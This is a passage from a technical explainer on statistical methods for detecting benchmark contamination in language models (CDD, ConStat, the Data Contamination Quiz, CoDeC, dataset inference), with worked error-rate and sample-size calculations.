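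Hidden reasoning also makes peakedness harder to interpret. Suppose the model's reasoning settles on each of four plans equally often, and the model always writes the same program for a given plan. The plan then fully determines the final answer, but only about a quarter of the samples will match any one program. Conversely, a clean model that checks its work and corrects its mistakes may reach the same short answer in all 50 samples. Later training can weaken other detectors too, as Tao and colleagues found for leaks during reinforcement learning.

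Reasoning also makes the sampling more expensive. An auditor can't save money by stopping each answer at 100 tokens, because Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning counts towards the output limit, and a limit that low may cut off the response before the answer begins. If each of the 8,364 answers for HumanEval takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 100 tokens of program, the audit costs about $700 at Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens. The programs alone would cost about $33.

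The limits of query-only access don't apply to a model whose weights are public. An auditor with the right hardware can run the model at any temperature and read its token probabilities, and so can also use other detectors.

### What one flag means

Suppose an auditor does get a valid CDD score and it exceeds the threshold. The chance that the question leaked depends on CDD's error rates and on how common leaks are in the benchmark. If π is the share of questions that leaked, and t and f are again the true and false positive rates, then:

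P(leaked, given a flag) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to a benchmark of 1,000 questions, using the error rates implied by CDD's DETCON scores (65% and 22% on code, 96% and 55% on reasoning).

| Task | Questions that leaked | Leaked questions flagged | Clean questions flagged | Chance that a flagged question leaked | Chance that an unflagged question leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
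| Code | 5% | 32 | 205 | 14% | 2% |
| Code | 50% | 323 | 108 | 75% | 31% |
| Reasoning | 5% | 48 | 518 | 8% | 0.5% |
| Reasoning | 50% | 479 | 273 | 64% | 9% |

A flagged programming problem therefore has a 14% chance of having leaked in one benchmark and a 75% chance in another. An auditor needs to know roughly how much of the benchmark leaked to tell which figure applies.

A flag multiplies the odds of a leak by t/f, which is about 3 for code and 1.8 for reasoning. If 5% of the questions leaked, the odds before the test are 1 to 19, and a flag on a programming problem raises them to about 3 to 19. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, t/f would have to be 171. If CDD still detected 65% of the leaks, its false positive rate would have to fall below 0.4%.

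An auditor can also work backwards from the share of questions flagged, r, to estimate how many leaked:

π = (r − f) / (t − f)

In the ChatGPT audit, the stricter rule flagged 41.5% of HumanEval problems (r) for the November version. If the rule still caught 65% of leaks and never flagged a clean problem, as on CodeForces, about 64% of HumanEval had leaked. If the 11% flagged on HumanEval_R were all false alarms and the original problems had the same false positive rate, the estimate would be 57%. If the false positive rate on problems that are easy for ChatGPT was 41.5%, the estimate would be zero. The audit's results don't rule out any of these figures, because Dong and colleagues never measured the stricter rule's error rates on a model like ChatGPT.

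### How many questions an audit needs

Flags that are weak evidence about one question can still be useful in large numbers. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many questions a test needs before a result of "no evidence" means much. Their measure of a detector's strength is the difference between its average scores on contaminated and clean questions, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores. If this strength is e, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a leak, the number of questions needed is roughly:

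m ≈ (2.49 / (πe))²

For a detector that gives only a yes-or-no result, e is (t − f)/√(f(1 − f)). CDD's rates on code put e at about 1.04. The auditor would need about 2,300 questions to detect a leak covering 5% of a benchmark, but only about 23 if half had leaked. With HumanEval's 164 problems, CDD could reliably detect a leak only if it covered at least about 19% of the benchmark. A smaller leak could go unnoticed, so a negative result would not show that the benchmark was clean.

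These numbers assume the auditor already knows the average score for clean questions, and they are optimistic for small audits. When Shihab and colleagues tested the formula, the number of questions it recommended failed in all nine settings that had passed their validity checks. They recommend simulating the planned test instead.

Each question counts as one observation, however many answers the auditor samples. Drawing 500 samples for one question measures its peakedness more precisely but adds no information about the other questions. An auditor who treats 50 samples from each of 164 problems as 8,200 independent observations will greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

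### Tests that judge a whole benchmark

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) needs only a model's scores, so it works with any interface that returns answers. It defines a model as contaminated if the model does better on a benchmark than its performance on similar questions would predict. Under this definition, a leaked question that didn't raise the score doesn't count as contamination.

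The tester chooses a reference benchmark, which can be a reworded version of the original, a set of new questions of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same skill. The tester then runs other models on both benchmarks and fits a curve that predicts a model's score on the original from its score on the reference. In one illustration, a model gets 60% on the reference benchmark, and the curve predicts 37% on the original. Its actual score is 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. To measure the uncertainty, the tester repeats the calculation on random resamples of the questions and the reference models.

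The ChatGPT audit lacked this correction for difficulty. If other models that solve 47% of HumanEval_R typically solve 70% of HumanEval, ChatGPT's 72% would be unremarkable. If they typically solve 50%, the same score would suggest about 22 points of inflation. Dong and colleagues didn't report other models' results on the rewritten problems, so their paper doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

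Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had trained on benchmark questions or reworded versions of them. It detected 98% of the models when the reference was new questions, and 89% of the 46 models trained on the original wording when the reference was reworded questions. Its estimates of score inflation closely matched the score gap between the leaked and unleaked halves of each benchmark (r² = 0.94).

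ConStat's estimates depend heavily on the choice of reference. When it compared GSM8K with MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, it estimated 39 points of inflation for Microsoft's small model Phi-2. The paper suggests that much of this probably came from the format, since GSM8K let the model write out its reasoning and MathQA required a single letter. Contaminated reference models raise the predicted score, which hides some of the inflation.

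The Data Contamination Quiz tests whether a model can recognise the original text of a benchmark item. Each question shows the original, three versions in which GPT-4 has replaced some words with synonyms, and the option "none of these". Because models tend to favour certain answer letters, Golchin and Surdeanu first give the model a quiz that contains only altered versions. They then place the originals under the letters it rarely chose. The share of originals the model picks is the upper estimate of contamination. The lower estimate subtracts the share expected from its letter preferences.

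One test of the quiz used GPT-3.5 trained on 1,000 items from a set of meeting summaries. When all 100 quiz items came from the training data, the upper estimate of contamination was 87%. It was 49% when half did and 3% when none did. On HumanEval, the quiz gave 56–57% for GPT-4, more than twice OpenAI's own estimate. Either OpenAI's search for shared runs of characters missed some leaks, or the quiz overestimated them. A model might, for instance, pick the original because the versions with synonyms sound less natural. The 3% result is evidence against that explanation, but only for ordinary prose.

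The quiz detects only word-for-word leaks. Golchin and Surdeanu ran it at temperature 0 and limited each answer to one token, settings that don't suit current reasoning models. On Claude Fable 5.2, a limit that low would leave no room for the answer. A tester could allow longer responses and read only the final letter, but would have to check the error rates again because reasoning may change how the model chooses.

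*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoDeC, which measures whether seeing other items from a dataset helps a model predict another. These examples usually help with an unfamiliar dataset, but they may not help if the model already knows its style and content. The score is the share of items for which the examples make the model less confident. In tests on models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%. But it needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work through an interface that returns only text.

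It also does not reliably distinguish a model trained on the test questions from one trained only on similar questions. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the score also became high on MMLU questions they had left out of the training. This matters because many benchmarks publish a training set that developers may legitimately use.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two versions of dataset inference, but not CDD, on 25 models. Dataset inference combines many weak signs of training across a whole dataset and compares the result with that for data the model hasn't seen. One version needs real unseen data for the comparison, and the other generates its own. Only 201 of the 335 evaluations (60%) gave the correct result.

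The three methods failed in different ways. In one test with 32 cases, CoDeC flagged every dataset, so it was right only about the half that the models had trained on. The version of dataset inference that uses real data got 28 of those cases right because the seen and unseen texts came from the same sources. It did worse on ordinary benchmarks, reporting that all three OLMo 2 models had trained on the training sets of MMLU and the reading benchmark DROP when they had trained on neither. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the method was detecting differences between each benchmark's training and test questions. The version that generates its own comparison data needs far more text than a typical benchmark contains.

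Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests can supplement a developer's records of its training data but can't yet replace them.
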